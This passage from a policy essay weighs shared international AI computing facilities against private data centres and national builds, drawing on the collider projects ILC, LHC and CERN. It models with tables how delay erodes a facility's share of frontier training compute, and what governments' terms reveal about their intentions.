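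The other choice is to attract a private data centre. In July 2025 OpenAI, the British company Nscale and the Norwegian firm Aker announced a site near Narvik, in northern Norway, which was to have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Private companies planned to pay for it, so Norway did not have to fund half of it or persuade partners to join.

Demand for such sites is high. Nearly half of Meta's commitments, close to 400 billion dollars, are for data-centre leases that have not yet begun, some running for 30 years. A country with cheap electricity and fast permits can compete for that business. It would receive tax revenue and construction work, and could ask for some of the computing time, as the EU's gigafactory scheme does. But it would not share ownership of the models, and a tenant with a 30-year lease would have first claim on the power.

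For most middle-sized states, a shared facility has to be a better option than a rented cluster or a foreign company's data centre, both of which are available sooner, whereas the ILC's potential partners had no Higgs factory they could rent instead.

### How quickly a delayed AI facility falls behind

Engineers could still build the collider they designed in 2013, and its purpose is not outdated. But the delay lost the physicists some goodwill. One member of Japan's 2022 panel warned that repeatedly raising hopes abroad without making progress would undermine confidence in the country's particle physicists.

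An AI facility's computing needs keep rising. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year since 2010. It also estimates that chip performance per dollar rises much more slowly, by about 30% a year.

At these two rates, a delay of a few years would leave a facility with a fixed budget far behind the largest training runs. Suppose governments agree on a sum that would buy enough chips for the largest training run of the day, but they buy the chips only when the facility opens three years later. The same money would then buy 2.2 times as much computing power. If frontier runs had grown fourfold each year, the largest run would need 64 times as much, so the facility could provide about 3% of the computing power for that run.

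| Delay before opening | Share of a frontier run, if runs grow fourfold a year | Share if runs grow twofold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33% | 65% |
| 2 years | 11% | 42% |
| 3 years | 3% | 27% |
| 4.5 years, as long as CERN took to found | 0.6% | 14% |

Training runs may well grow more slowly than they did up to 2024, since money and electricity are limited, and the right-hand column shows that slower case. The facility falls far behind in either case. Planners could allow for growth by asking for a much larger budget at the start, but finance ministries would have to approve a sum based on a forecast of how large frontier training runs will become.

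Under the EU's scheme, a large gigafactory must reach the equivalent of at least 100,000 H100s in its second phase, which depends on a budget that starts in 2028. Elon Musk's company xAI began running that many H100s in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, and says it built the site in 122 days. Brussels has reportedly demanded more powerful chips, which may be an attempt to catch up.

A delayed treaty would have similar trouble with its rules. MacAskill's limit on training outside the project is about fifty times the compute used to train GPT-4. If frontier training compute grows fourfold a year, it increases fiftyfold in less than three years. Negotiators who took longer than that would have to keep changing the threshold or use one that adjusts automatically.

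Chips age more slowly than these figures suggest. In 2025 Amazon shortened the period over which it writes off some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, but Meta lengthened its own to five and a half years at about the same time. Companies evidently still earn money from old chips by using them to run finished models and train smaller ones. A facility that opened late would still be useful for safety research, public services and training models of moderate size. Because researchers also find ways to get the same performance from less computing power, the facility could probably train a model as good as the best one at the time of the agreement, though by then governments could rent something better.

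### Whether urgency speeds up a shared project or ends it

A government that loses by waiting could declare first, or it could leave the negotiations and build alone. A small model with invented numbers shows when each is likely.

Suppose a shared facility would give a state a gain of 3 if it opened today, and that the gain halves with every year of delay. If the state waits for another state to declare, negotiations take three years and the gain falls to about 0.4. If it declares first, negotiations take only one year, and its gain is 1.1 after subtracting 0.4 for the worse terms it accepts. The state could also start a national centre at once, with a value that depends on the state's wealth and industry. The collider differs because its gain does not shrink with delay and no state could build it alone.

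| | Wait for another state | Declare first | Build alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collider | **3** | 2.6 | 0 |
| AI facility, state with a weak industry | 0.4 | **1.1** | 0.2 |
| AI facility, state with a strong industry | 0.4 | 1.1 | **2** |

Each row's best choice is in bold. Urgency ends the waiting in both AI cases, but only the weaker state comes to negotiate. The stronger state leaves, although it would make the better host because it has more power, engineers and chips. The model's assumption that declaring first shortens the negotiations held for the LHC but not for the Super Collider.

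The stronger state would stay in a shared project if its partners could join without delaying it. It could start a national centre at once and sell places in it later, much as CERN did with the LHC. It would then take the same first step whether it intended to share the facility or keep it, so a new data centre in Texas or Bavaria is poor evidence of either intention.

The terms a government offers are better evidence of whether it still intends to share. A government that is moving first for the sake of a shared facility would reserve part of the capacity for partners, publish a price for joining and accept limits on its power to cut them off, all before it knew who would sign. One that had given up on sharing would sell the spare capacity to its own companies or on short contracts that it could end at will. How its allies spend their money matters as much. If they sign long leases with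 private providers, they will have little left for a joint project, even if they stay in the talks.

The American order of June 2026 made doing nothing look riskier, so if urgency favours sharing, new money should have gone to joint projects. The European Future AI Lab was announced within six months, which fits that prediction. But the governments are contributing largely in kind, so the lab is weak evidence of how much they would pay for new machines.

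The EU's gigafactories should offer a clearer test in early 2027, once the deadlines for binding pledges have passed. If governments let their pledges lapse and then announced national computing centres of similar size, that would be strong evidence that urgency had led them away from shared facilities. If they let their pledges lapse and built nothing, it would be more likely that they had never felt much urgency.
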